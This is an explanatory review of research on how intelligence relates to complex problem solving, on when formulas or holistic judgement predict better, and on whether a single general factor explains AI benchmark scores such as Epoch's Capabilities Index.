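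None of these problems would reduce a strong correlation to zero, but several together could hide a moderate one, especially in a small study. With 30 participants, chance alone typically shifts a correlation by nearly 0.2.

An experiment by Hussy and Granzow, described in Funke's *Solving Complex Problems*, is harder to explain this way. They varied how many variables a simulation had and how much of it participants could see. Intelligence correlated with success only when there were few variables and participants could see how the system was doing. This supports Dörner, unless results in the harder versions were also noisier.

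### The pooled results

Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, combined 47 studies, which contained 60 independent samples and 13,740 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and success was 0.43. Süß and Kretzschmar give the range of uncertainty as 0.37 to 0.49 and report how the average differed between kinds of simulation:

| Kind of simulation | Average correlation | Share of variance that intelligence accounts for | How often the more intelligent of two people does better |
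| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.43 | 19% | 64% |
| Sets of small systems, such as MicroDYN | 0.58 | 34% | 70% |
| Lifelike simulations, such as Tailorshop | 0.34 | 12% | 61% |

The third column is the square of the correlation. The figures in the last column hold if both scores follow a bell curve and the two people are picked at random. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

IQ therefore does predict success in managing such systems, contrary to the claim that the two are unrelated. But intelligence explains only 19% of the variance in success on average, and 12% in the lifelike simulations. An employer choosing between two applicants by IQ alone would pick the worse factory manager about two times in five.

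Some of the unexplained variance is measurement error. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020), in *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, report that the correlation for sets of small systems rises to 0.72 after correction for this error, so intelligence would account for about half of the variance. The size of the effect is less clear for lifelike simulations. Funke and colleagues cite two studies that tried to remove measurement error from Tailorshop scores and found correlations of 0.76 and 0.86 with reasoning. Greiff and colleagues also tried to remove it but found a correlation of only 0.24.

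Funke and colleagues blame the low figure partly on how Greiff's team scored the simulation, treating the months of a single run as separate test questions. A participant who sets up the factory perfectly in the first month can then do nothing and still get a perfect score for every later month, so the months largely repeat the same information. Greiff's team also compared this one run with 28 small tasks. In their reply, *Sometimes More is Too Much*, Greiff and colleagues complain that comparisons between such tests had long relied more on opinion than on data. The complaint is fair, but estimates for Tailorshop range from 0.24 to 0.86, so nobody yet knows the true figure.

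### The role of knowledge

Knowledge of the system also helps explain why the correlation differs between simulations. Before the Berlin pupils ran the factory, they had a guided introduction and took a test on how it worked. Their test scores correlated at 0.51 with success, compared with 0.34 for reasoning. When Süß and Kretzschmar took knowledge into account, the direct effect of reasoning was too small to distinguish from zero.

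They suggest that good reasoners may have learned more about business over the years, or may have been better at working out how this particular factory behaved. The second explanation fits their data better, because reasoning correlated at only 0.21 with general knowledge of economics but at 0.46 with knowledge of the factory. If so, intelligence helped the pupils mainly by helping them learn the system.

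General knowledge matters less when participants can't see how a simulation relates to the real world. The simulated forestry company used made-up names for its trees and pests, and participants' knowledge of real forestry had no clear effect on their success.

The importance of intelligence can also change as a person learns. *The fuzzy relationship of intelligence and problem solving in computer simulations* (Leutner, 2002) reports two experiments with a simulation of hunger in the Sahel, one with 200 students and one in which 28 young adults repeated the task ten times. Intelligence and success were only weakly correlated when participants knew little about the subject. The correlation rose as they learned more, then fell again. This fits the idea that the class of a problem depends on who faces it. People need some knowledge of a system to reason about it, but once they know it thoroughly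 they can follow a routine. Two studies of the same simulation can therefore find different correlations because one used better-informed participants.

### Whether there is a separate ability

In *What you see is what you (don't) get*, Greiff and Martin (2014) adopt a more modest form of Dörner's idea, treating complex problem solving as an ability distinct from any one test of it. The PISA survey, which compares education systems, tested complex problem solving in 15-year-olds in more than 40 countries. If there is such an ability, people who do well in one simulation should do well in others, and intelligence should not fully explain why.

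Süß and Kretzschmar describe a study in which university students ran three lifelike simulations: Tailorshop, a power plant and a high-technology company with three simulated competitors. Success in one correlated with success in another at only 0.22 to 0.38, and intelligence explained almost all of what the three results had in common. The rest of each result was specific to that simulation or due to chance. The Berlin pupils had run an earlier version of Tailorshop the year before, and their results from the two years correlated at 0.49. Similarly, intelligence and prior knowledge completely accounted for this correlation.

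Lifelike simulations show little sign of a general talent for handling complexity that IQ tests don't measure. A single IQ score captures most of the ability that carries over from one simulation to another. But little ability carries over, so the score poorly predicts how someone will do in any particular simulation.

The small systems are better evidence for a separate ability, because their results agree closely with one another and several studies found that reasoning did not fully explain them. However, the same strategy works on all of these tasks, so their results are bound to agree. Funke and colleagues think MicroDYN may measure only a mixture of intelligence and skill at scientific experiments.

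### Grades and jobs

If a simulation measures something that IQ tests miss, it should improve predictions of how people do in real life. Whether it does so for school and university grades depends on how broadly researchers measure intelligence. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study of 227 German university students in which two tests made of small systems improved predictions of grades based on a narrow test of reasoning with figures, but not predictions based on a broad measure of general intelligence. Among 560 high school students in Luxembourg, scores on such a test correlated at 0.39 on average with measures of achievement, but at 0.15 once the researchers controlled for reasoning.

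Lifelike simulations do somewhat better at predicting success at work. Martin Kersting gave police officers an intelligence test and two simulations, including Tailorshop, and compared the results with their job performance over 20 months. Süß and Kretzschmar report that the measures together accounted for about a quarter of the variance in performance. Intelligence alone contributed 7.3%, success in the simulations 3.9%, and what the officers learned about the simulated systems 3.0%, while the rest was common to more than one measure. The simulations therefore improved the prediction, but by less than the intelligence test did.

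Funke and colleagues found less support for using small systems to predict success at work. One study found no relation between MicroDYN scores and how complex people's jobs were, and another found that such scores explained an extra 1% of the variance in wages. Small systems did slightly better than Tailorshop at predicting science grades, perhaps because exploring a small system is much like running an experiment. Each kind of test seems to best predict the activities it resembles. But few of these studies involve working adults, and as of 2017 nobody had used the small systems to test managers, political advisers or scientists.

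### Complicated systems with hidden rules

In Snowden's terms, small linear simulations such as MicroDYN are complicated rather than complex, and close to simple for someone who knows the strategy. A participant has to probe before responding, but the probes reveal rules that stay fixed. In the handball task, for example, the simulated players never get bored with training A or start to resent the coach.

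Dörner and Funke, longtime opponents, wrote a paper together in 2017 after more than forty years of argument, and they agree in rejecting the label "complex" for these tests. They suggest distinguishing simple problems from complex ones by whether it helps to vary one thing at a time, and they find it hard to imagine a manager running a business that way.

A system can also be difficult to control without being complex. In another experiment that Funke describes, 54 students had to control the temperature of a cold store with a steering wheel whose effect was delayed. Only about a fifth succeeded, and some of those could not explain the rules they were using. But the store followed a fixed two-line formula, and anyone who had it could have worked out the right settings beforehand.

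Under Snowden and Boone's definition, even Tailorshop is complicated rather than complex. Its workers and customers react to what the participant does, but they follow fixed equations, so customers never learn to wait for a sale and workers never join a union. The factory may well feel complex to a pupil who has 50 minutes and can't see the equations, and it shares some of the difficulty of a complex system. But the main experiments test whether IQ predicts success in changing systems with hidden rules. They provide much less evidence about systems whose rules change because people are learning from one another.

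The correlation falls from 0.58 in the small systems to 0.34 in the lifelike ones. It is risky to extrapolate this decline to a real market, because the lifelike simulations also give noisier scores and depend more on prior knowledge. A long career in one market might reduce the noise and let intelligent people build up more knowledge, which would strengthen the correlation.

### Why the correlation may not hold for machines

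All these correlations, like *g*, describe differences between people, so they depend on who is in the group. Human brains share the same basic design, so whatever makes one brain work better than another may improve many abilities at once. Machines can differ in design, and an engineer can improve one ability without changing the others.

Hambrick and colleagues cite a large study in which working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, correlated above 0.9 with reasoning. In people, a tester could therefore almost use one as a measure of the other. But a laptop can hold millions of numbers while it calculates, and this doesn't show whether it can reason.

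Similarly, people taking MicroDYN have to think of varying one thing at a time, or recognise that this strategy applies, and intelligent people are more likely to do so. But a programmer could write the strategy and the arithmetic for reaching the targets in a few lines of code. The program would score almost perfectly on the handball team and the other small systems, but could not attempt a reasoning test or run the shirt factory. Coaching can also weaken the link between intelligence and scores in people, since a pupil who has been taught the strategy no longer has to discover it.

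## Experiments on holistic judgement and formal analysis in people

The simulation studies compared people with one another, while other experiments compare ways of reaching an answer. Formal analysis means following an explicit rule, model or calculation. Holistic judgement means reaching an overall verdict without an explicit rule for combining the evidence. Snowden and Boone advise leaders to analyse complicated situations but not complex ones, which suggests that analysis works better in complicated situations and holistic judgement in complex ones. If so, someone who is good only at analysis could rank high in complicated settings and low in complex ones, and a single score would describe their ability poorly.

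### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared people's predictions, mostly those of clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included academic success, recidivism and violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

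A much larger meta-analysis, published by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, gave a less one-sided result. Across 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

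Many of these tasks look complex in Snowden and Boone's sense. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime depends partly on his family, his employer and the police, who all react to him and to one another. A formula that adds up points for his age and earlier convictions ignores nearly all of this, so its success needs explaining.

Much of the explanation is consistency. Kahneman and Klein point out that judges who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. The lens model equation, which Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984), in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, use to study expert judgement, shows how much this matters:

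r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²).

Here r is the correlation between a judge's predictions and the outcomes. Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the available facts predicts the outcomes, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum of the same facts fits the judge's predictions. G is the correlation between the two sums. C is the correlation between the first sum's errors and the judge's departures from the second sum, so it reflects any insight that a weighted sum can't express.

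If G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.7, Rₛ is 0.8 and C is zero, the judge's accuracy is about 0.50. If somebody works out the judge's weights and applies them mechanically, Rₛ rises to 1 and accuracy to 0.63. To do as well without the formula, the judge would need a C of about 0.29.

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg compared 29 clinicians with formulas that imitated their judgements. The clinicians used the personality test profiles of 861 patients to decide whether each was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to the test's 11 scales, then applied those weights to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the clinicians lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from any insight into individual cases.

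Statisticians also set a formula's weights in advance, from many past cases, so a vivid detail in one case can't change them. Meehl thought clinicians tended to ignore base rates, or how common an outcome is overall. If 10 of 100 patients become violent, a clinician who predicts violence for 30 of the 100 will be wrong about at least 20.

A formula can predict reoffending well without explaining why any particular person reoffends, as long as about the same share of people with similar records reoffend each year. A setting can therefore be regular enough to predict many cases even when individual cases are hard to explain.

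Judgement is still valuable when an important fact is too rare to have a weight in a formula. Meehl's example was a man who regularly goes to the cinema but has just broken his leg. A formula based on his habits predicts that he will go, and anyone who knows about the leg should overrule it.

Sometimes the two methods differ more in how readily they give a positive answer than in skill. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) found that differences between doctors and formal rules probably came from different thresholds for calling a patient ill. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A doctor correctly identifies 95 of them and raises 270 false alarms, while a rule identifies 85 and raises 90. The rule makes fewer mistakes, 105 against 275, but the doctor is the better choice if missing an illness is more than 18 times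 as bad as a false alarm.

### Highway engineers judging roads

In the clinical studies, statisticians usually fitted the formulas to data. People who devise their own formulas may do it badly, so Hammond and colleagues tested whether the same person judges more accurately by intuition or with a formula of their own. They recruited 21 highway engineers, who each spent about 20 hours on the project and judged the same 40 stretches of rural road in Colorado.

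The engineers first judged each road's beauty, safety and capacity from film strips, which encouraged intuition because they had to take in many visual details at once. In a later session, they judged the roads from bar graphs of each road's main features. Finally, they wrote formulas for calculating the three qualities from those features. Hammond and colleagues expected beauty to suit intuition, capacity to suit calculation and safety to suit a mixture of the two.

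| Quality | What counted as the right answer | Engineers who did best with their own formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty | Ratings by 91 members of the public | 18 of 21 |
| Safety | The accident rate over seven years | 10 of 21 |
| Capacity | A figure calculated from the official highway manual | 9 of 20 |

Hammond and colleagues emphasise that analysis did not always work best. For safety and capacity, just over half of the engineers did better with the films or the graphs than with their formulas. But the formulas were compared with two other methods, and if all three were equally good, each would come first for about seven engineers by chance. The formulas came first more often than that for all three qualities, though for safety and capacity the difference is small enough to be chance.

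Some formulas failed because of slips. One engineer meant to give the less important features a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8. His formula's answers hardly correlated with the actual accident rates (0.07) and were wrong by 44 on average, on a scale he intended to run from 0 to 32. Another engineer included an extra minus sign, so his capacity formula ranked the roads roughly backwards, with a correlation of −0.57. After the researchers corrected this and a smaller mistake, his formula was the most accurate of all, with a correlation of 0.88. Engineers made errors that could ruin their whole performance less often when they judged from films or graphs.

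Hammond and colleagues report that intuition still often did better than analysis after they allowed for such slips. But the measure they used for this, G in the lens model equation, also removes the inconsistency from the engineers' ratings. That gives intuition an advantage it does not have in practice, because inconsistency is one of its main weaknesses.

The result for beauty was the opposite of the one predicted. The engineers had never tried to calculate beauty before, and 15 of them resorted to adding up the features. The public's ratings followed such a sum almost exactly. The engineers also seem to have added up features when they judged by eye, but less consistently. The formulas also used better information, since the figures for features such as colour and vegetation were averages of ratings by 14 of the same members of the public.

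*Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) and *intuitions about intuition* both cite the 1987 version of this study as evidence that people do best when their way of thinking matches the task. The 1984 report supports this only weakly. Engineers were less accurate when their thinking was further from what the task was supposed to require, with an average correlation of about −0.35, but the three methods ranked in the expected order only for capacity.

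All three qualities were also stable, since rating a road doesn't change it. The study therefore compares intuition and analysis on complicated problems and provides little evidence about complex ones.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

An expert's intuition depends on what experience has taught him. Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if people get accurate and timely feedback, and wicked if feedback is missing or misleading. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats his example of a meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current information, and soon finds out whether she was right. A manager who hires staff sees how the people he chose turn out, but not how the people he rejected would have done, so he can grow confident in a method that doesn't work.

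This distinction is independent of the four classes. The weather is chaotic in the mathematical sense, but it is a kind environment for someone who forecasts the next day. A machine whose faults appear ten years after a repair may be only complicated, but it is a wicked environment for the mechanic. People can also change how kind an environment is. Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* that engineers should build kind systems.

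Kahneman and Klein started with opposing views of intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition is often flawed. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Klein had studied fire commanders, who rarely compared options. They usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and used it if they found no problem.

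Klein's fellow researchers also studied nurses who could tell that newborn babies had dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew. The researchers asked about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but both concluded that intuition is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had a good chance to learn its regularities. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) explains that there must be stable relations between signs people can identify and what happens next, and that learners need long practice with quick, clear feedback. How confident an expert feels is not a reliable guide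 to whether their intuition is right.

An environment can meet the first condition and still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give the examples of poker and warfare, in which the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. Both involve opponents who adapt, so expert intuition can develop in some complex settings. Kahneman and Klein think people can't develop such intuition for predicting the prices of individual shares or political events far in the future.

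*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots and accountants do well, while court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers do badly. Nearly all the professions in the second group involve predicting or interpreting what people do, whereas most in the first deal with physical things or numbers. If holistic judgement were the right method for complex settings, one would expect nearly the opposite result.

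Analysis can also help in complex settings such as political forecasting. Tetlock found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. He later ran a tournament with shorter-range questions, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union within a set period. Scores ranged from 0 (perfect) to 2, and always giving a probability of 50% would score 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37.

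Some of that gap may have been luck, since people who come top of a contest are often lucky as well as good. But the best group's score fell to 0.07 by the end of the second year. Most of its members had no special knowledge of the subjects. They did well partly by breaking a question into parts and considering what would make the answer yes or no, though they still had to judge how much weight to give each reason. A formula that combined many people's forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86% of the daily forecasts.

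Good feedback doesn't by itself make intuition better than analysis. Hogarth describes a trade-off in which intuition can be biased, but people who use analysis may not know the right rule or may apply it wrongly. Mistakes become more likely as the analysis seems more complex to them. Suppose a shopkeeper guesses her weekly takings and is always £40 out. Her spreadsheet is exact in 19 weeks out of 20 but £1,000 out in the other, because of a misplaced decimal point. The spreadsheet is more accurate 95% of the time, but its average error is £50, compared with £40 for her guesses.

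### Simple rules under uncertainty

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules often beat elaborate calculation when people have few past cases to learn from. He explains this by dividing the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the method had learned from a different sample of cases. Noise is variation in the outcomes that no method can predict.

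Suppose a baker sells 100 loaves on an average Monday, with a standard deviation of 30, but doesn't know this average. She could forecast Monday's sales using Tuesday's average, which she knows is 90. This forecast has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its squared error is 100 plus noise. She could instead average the last few Mondays, which has no bias but a variance of 900 divided by the number of Mondays. Its squared error is 225 plus noise with four Mondays, and 25 plus noise with 36. Tuesday's average is the better forecast until she has nine Mondays to average.

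If her customers' habits change every six weeks, she will never have nine comparable Mondays, however long she stays in business. A changing environment therefore has much the same effect as a small sample, which is why Gigerenzer's argument matters for complex settings.

Take-the-best is one of his simple rules. To decide which of two cities is larger, a person first checks the most reliable cue, such as whether either is the national capital. If only one is, the person chooses it and ignores everything else. If the cue doesn't separate them, the person moves to the next one. In a 1999 study, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard method that estimates a weight for every cue. They used 20 real data sets, fitting each method to half of the cases and testing it on the other half.

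| Method | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases | Average number of cues used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% | 7.7 |

Regression fitted the known cases better than take-the-best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new cases, while that of take-the-best fell by only four. Take-the-best was therefore three points more accurate on new cases. This difference is small, and regression would match take-the-best if it had enough stable data to estimate its weights well.

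The roads in Hammond and colleagues' study are another example. The best possible weights for ten features gave a correlation of 0.86 with the accident rate. Equal weights, with only the direction of each feature's effect taken from the data, still gave 0.77. The 0.86 would also fall more on new roads, because it depends on ten estimated weights.

However, take-the-best and equal weighting are explicit rules, so their success supports simple formal methods rather than holistic judgement. Gigerenzer thinks that many good intuitions come from rules like these, which people follow without knowing it. If he is right, the difference between intuition and analysis matters less than how much a method estimates from limited evidence.

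### Which settings favour which method

The evidence points to a few properties of a setting that predict which method will do better.

| Property | Trained judgement | Formula with fitted weights | Simple rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No usable regularity | No better than chance | No better than chance | No better than chance |
| Slow or misleading feedback | Little improvement with experience | Works if somebody keeps accurate records of the outcomes | Works if somebody already knows which cues matter |
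| Few comparable past cases | Depends on experience of similar settings | Unreliable weights | Often the best choice |
| Regularities that change | Can adjust if feedback is quick | Goes out of date | Usually loses less |

Time matters as well, because a fire commander can't stop to calculate.

These properties match the four classes only loosely. In simple settings, a formula works because the rule is stable and obvious. In complicated ones, a formula works if somebody can build it correctly, and trained judgement can also do well if feedback is good. Complex settings vary most. A formula predicts reoffending better than a parole officer, an experienced poker player can trust some of his intuitions, and nobody forecasts politics well decades ahead. In settings that are chaotic in Snowden's sense, no method of prediction helps. Fire spreads in regular ways that a commander has learned, so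 a burning house isn't chaotic in this sense, though it may look that way to its owner.

The simple rule of using analysis in complicated settings and judgement in complex ones is therefore wrong. But Snowden and Boone's advice for complex settings is to run small experiments, and these studies did not test that advice. Participants in the studies judged cases and could not try something and see its effect.

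### Whether choosing the method is a general ability

If different settings favour different methods, the most general skill might be recognising which one to use. Dörner reported that people who switched easily between analytic and holistic thinking did better as mayors of Lohhausen. The best political forecasters did well on questions about many countries, which suggests a skill that carries over between subjects. But their questions were all of one broad type, and the tournament gave them feedback that politicians and managers rarely get.

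Other evidence suggests that people often choose badly between judgement and analysis. Kahneman stayed confident in his interviews even after seeing proof that they didn't work, so people can't rely on a strong feeling to decide when to trust their judgement. Hammond's engineers did change their way of thinking from task to task, 19 of the 21 in the expected direction. But the way the researchers presented the information affected the engineers' thinking at least as much as the nature of the problem did, partly because one of the presentations required them to write a formula.

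A tester could measure this skill directly by letting people choose between their own judgement and a formula in many settings, after finding out which is more accurate in each. Counting good choices would not be enough, because if the formula is better in eight settings out of ten, someone who always picks it is right 80% of the time without telling the settings apart.

A fairer score would be the rate at which a person picks the formula in settings where it is better, minus the rate at which they pick it in settings where judgement is better. Someone who always picks the formula would score 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who picks it in seven of the eight settings where it is better, and in neither of the two where judgement is better, would score 7/8 − 0 = 0.875. This score doesn't depend on how many settings of each kind the tester includes, but it does depend on how hard the two kinds are to tell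 apart.

The best choice can also differ from person to person. An experienced nurse may be right to trust her judgement about a baby when a new nurse should follow the checklist. The test would have to compare each person's choices with that person's own accuracy, so two people could make opposite choices in the same setting and both get full marks. It would measure how well people know the limits of their own judgement, so someone mediocre at the tasks could still score highly.

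## Whether one factor explains AI benchmark scores

Language models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. Researchers can check this, as psychologists did with people's test scores, because developers test each new model on dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings on pairs of its benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. Pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, were almost as closely correlated (0.68) as pairs from the same field (0.79).

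Chilson and Schwitzgebel's premise that different abilities are only weakly correlated is wrong for AI on these tests. But scores can be correlated for several reasons, and only some would justify calling one model more generally intelligent than another.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Averaging scores would be misleading because models are tested on different benchmarks. Once most new models score near 100% on a benchmark, developers move on to a harder one, so a model that scores 60% on a hard benchmark may be better than an older model that scores 90% on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) proposed a way to put all models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*).

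The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100%, and the benchmark's slope determines how steep the middle of the curve is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capability near its difficulty, but less useful for models far above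 or below it.

An invented example shows how the formula connects models that have taken different tests. Suppose that two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, each have a slope of 0.1, and that Easy has a difficulty of 140. Model P scores 50% on Easy, so its capability is 140. It scores 27% on Hard, which is the expected score when a benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above the model's capability, so Hard has a difficulty of 150. Model Q takes only Hard and scores 62%, which means that its capability is 5 points above the difficulty, at 155. The formula now predicts Q's score on Easy, which it never took:

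1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (155 − 140))) = 0.82, or 82%.

None of these values is known beforehand, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the actual scores. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The links between benchmarks therefore depended on models tested on several of them.

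The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a value has no meaning by itself, but a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That equivalence depends on the S-shaped curve, which Ho and colleagues chose for its simplicity. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another while leaving the models in the same order.

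One number per model predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance in actual scores on average, partly because the fit used the same scores. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails too often. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 62%. Newer models do better on both the capability estimates and METR's measure, so some agreement was to be expected.

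The errors also followed a pattern by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software bugs on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The software results would therefore be a better guide than the index for someone choosing a model to write software.

The index also weights benchmarks, and Epoch says that those carrying the most signal get more weight. The weights depend on each benchmark's slope and amount of random variation, which are estimated from the scores rather than set by hand. If one benchmark ranks models very differently from the rest, the best fit gives it a shallow slope or a lot of random variation, so it has little effect on any model's index. This is sensible for a badly made test, but a good test of a separate ability would be treated the same way. The weights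 therefore favour whatever most of the benchmarks have in common, which depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

### What factor studies have found

Researchers usually check whether one number is enough with principal component analysis or factor analysis. They use these methods to look for a few underlying scores that account for most of the differences between models on many tests. Factor analysis also allows for variation specific to one test, such as the effect of an oddly worded instruction. Researchers usually report the share of variance that the largest component or factor accounts for.

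This share depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they are related. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the largest component accounts for a share of

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*.

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 76% of the variance in scores with five tests but 71.5% with twenty. With five uncorrelated tests, it still explains 20%. A study with few tests therefore tends to make the common factor look stronger.

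Two early studies found a large common factor in AI benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cut a sample of 3,862 models from a public leaderboard to 591 because many were near-copies of one another. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, set out to forecast stronger models' performance from weaker models' scores. Their three largest components accounted for about 97% of the variance, most of it from the first. They associated these components with general ability, reasoning and programming.

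Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind the ECI, using only benchmarks created since 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked the factor over time. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compared it with tests adapted from neuropsychology. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined whether the factor merely reflects model size. *AGC-Bench* (2026) looked for a common factor in creative work.

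| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest factor or component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | About 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of the variance the factors account for |
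| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 kinds of creative task | 82% |

According to Krakauer, the largest component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores on mental tests. Most of the figures for AI are higher, but this doesn't mean that AI models are more general than people, because the share of variance, like *g*, describes differences within a group.

Epoch also found a smaller second component. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks that require many actions, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The component was only slightly larger than expected from random data, but it matches the specialisation that Ho and colleagues found when they checked their prediction errors.

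### The range of models in the sample

A group of models that differ greatly in overall strength will produce a strong common factor. Suppose each test score is the sum of a model's general strength and a separate strength at that test. If general strength has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models and each separate strength has one of 5, two tests correlate at 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. Among the best few models, general strength might vary by only 3 points. If the separate strengths still vary by 5, the correlation between the same two tests falls to 9/(9 + 25), or about 0.26. A buyer choosing among those models would then learn much less from a single overall score.

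Epoch gives a similar warning about its own correlations. Its data on METR's tests cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. A benchmark that covers only models from a short period is more likely to rank them differently from other benchmarks.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by calculating how much scores on each benchmark rose with release date and keeping only how far each model scored above or below that trend. The largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. Steady progress over time therefore accounts for only a small part of the common factor. But companies release large and small models at the same time, so differences in resources could still explain the remaining 77%.

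Krakauer also divided the models into periods and analysed four benchmarks in each. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next few months, and 64% among four from the period that began in September 2024. He thinks models are becoming more specialised as developers train them to reason at length and use tools. This is possible, but random scores for four models on four tests would often give a share of around 64%. The newest models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, which leaves less room for them to differ. Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

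He also found that after removing the general component from the five benchmarks, the remaining scores correlated at −0.24 on average. He takes this as a sign that general ability had been hiding trade-offs between more specialised abilities. The result is weak evidence of trade-offs, because removing the general component makes a negative average almost unavoidable. The five benchmarks contributed nearly equally to that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on one test has to be below average on others. For five tests with equal variation, the average correlation would be −1/4 even if there were no real trade-offs.

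In these remaining scores, the two benchmarks with the hardest mathematics and science questions were positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53), while arithmetic and hard science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). This pattern fits two somewhat different skills, but it comes from only 19 models.

### Whether the factor is just size

Models with more parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, do better on most benchmarks. Kearns argues that the common factor in earlier studies mostly reflected the number of parameters, and that researchers had mistaken a feature of the models' design for an ability.

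He first fitted an ordinary factor model to scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning and language puzzles. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors, and the AI models' size predicted about 47% of the differences in their scores on that factor. He then built an alternative in which size affects several abilities, and these affect the test scores along an S-shaped curve. In this version, three main factors replaced the dominant one and accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

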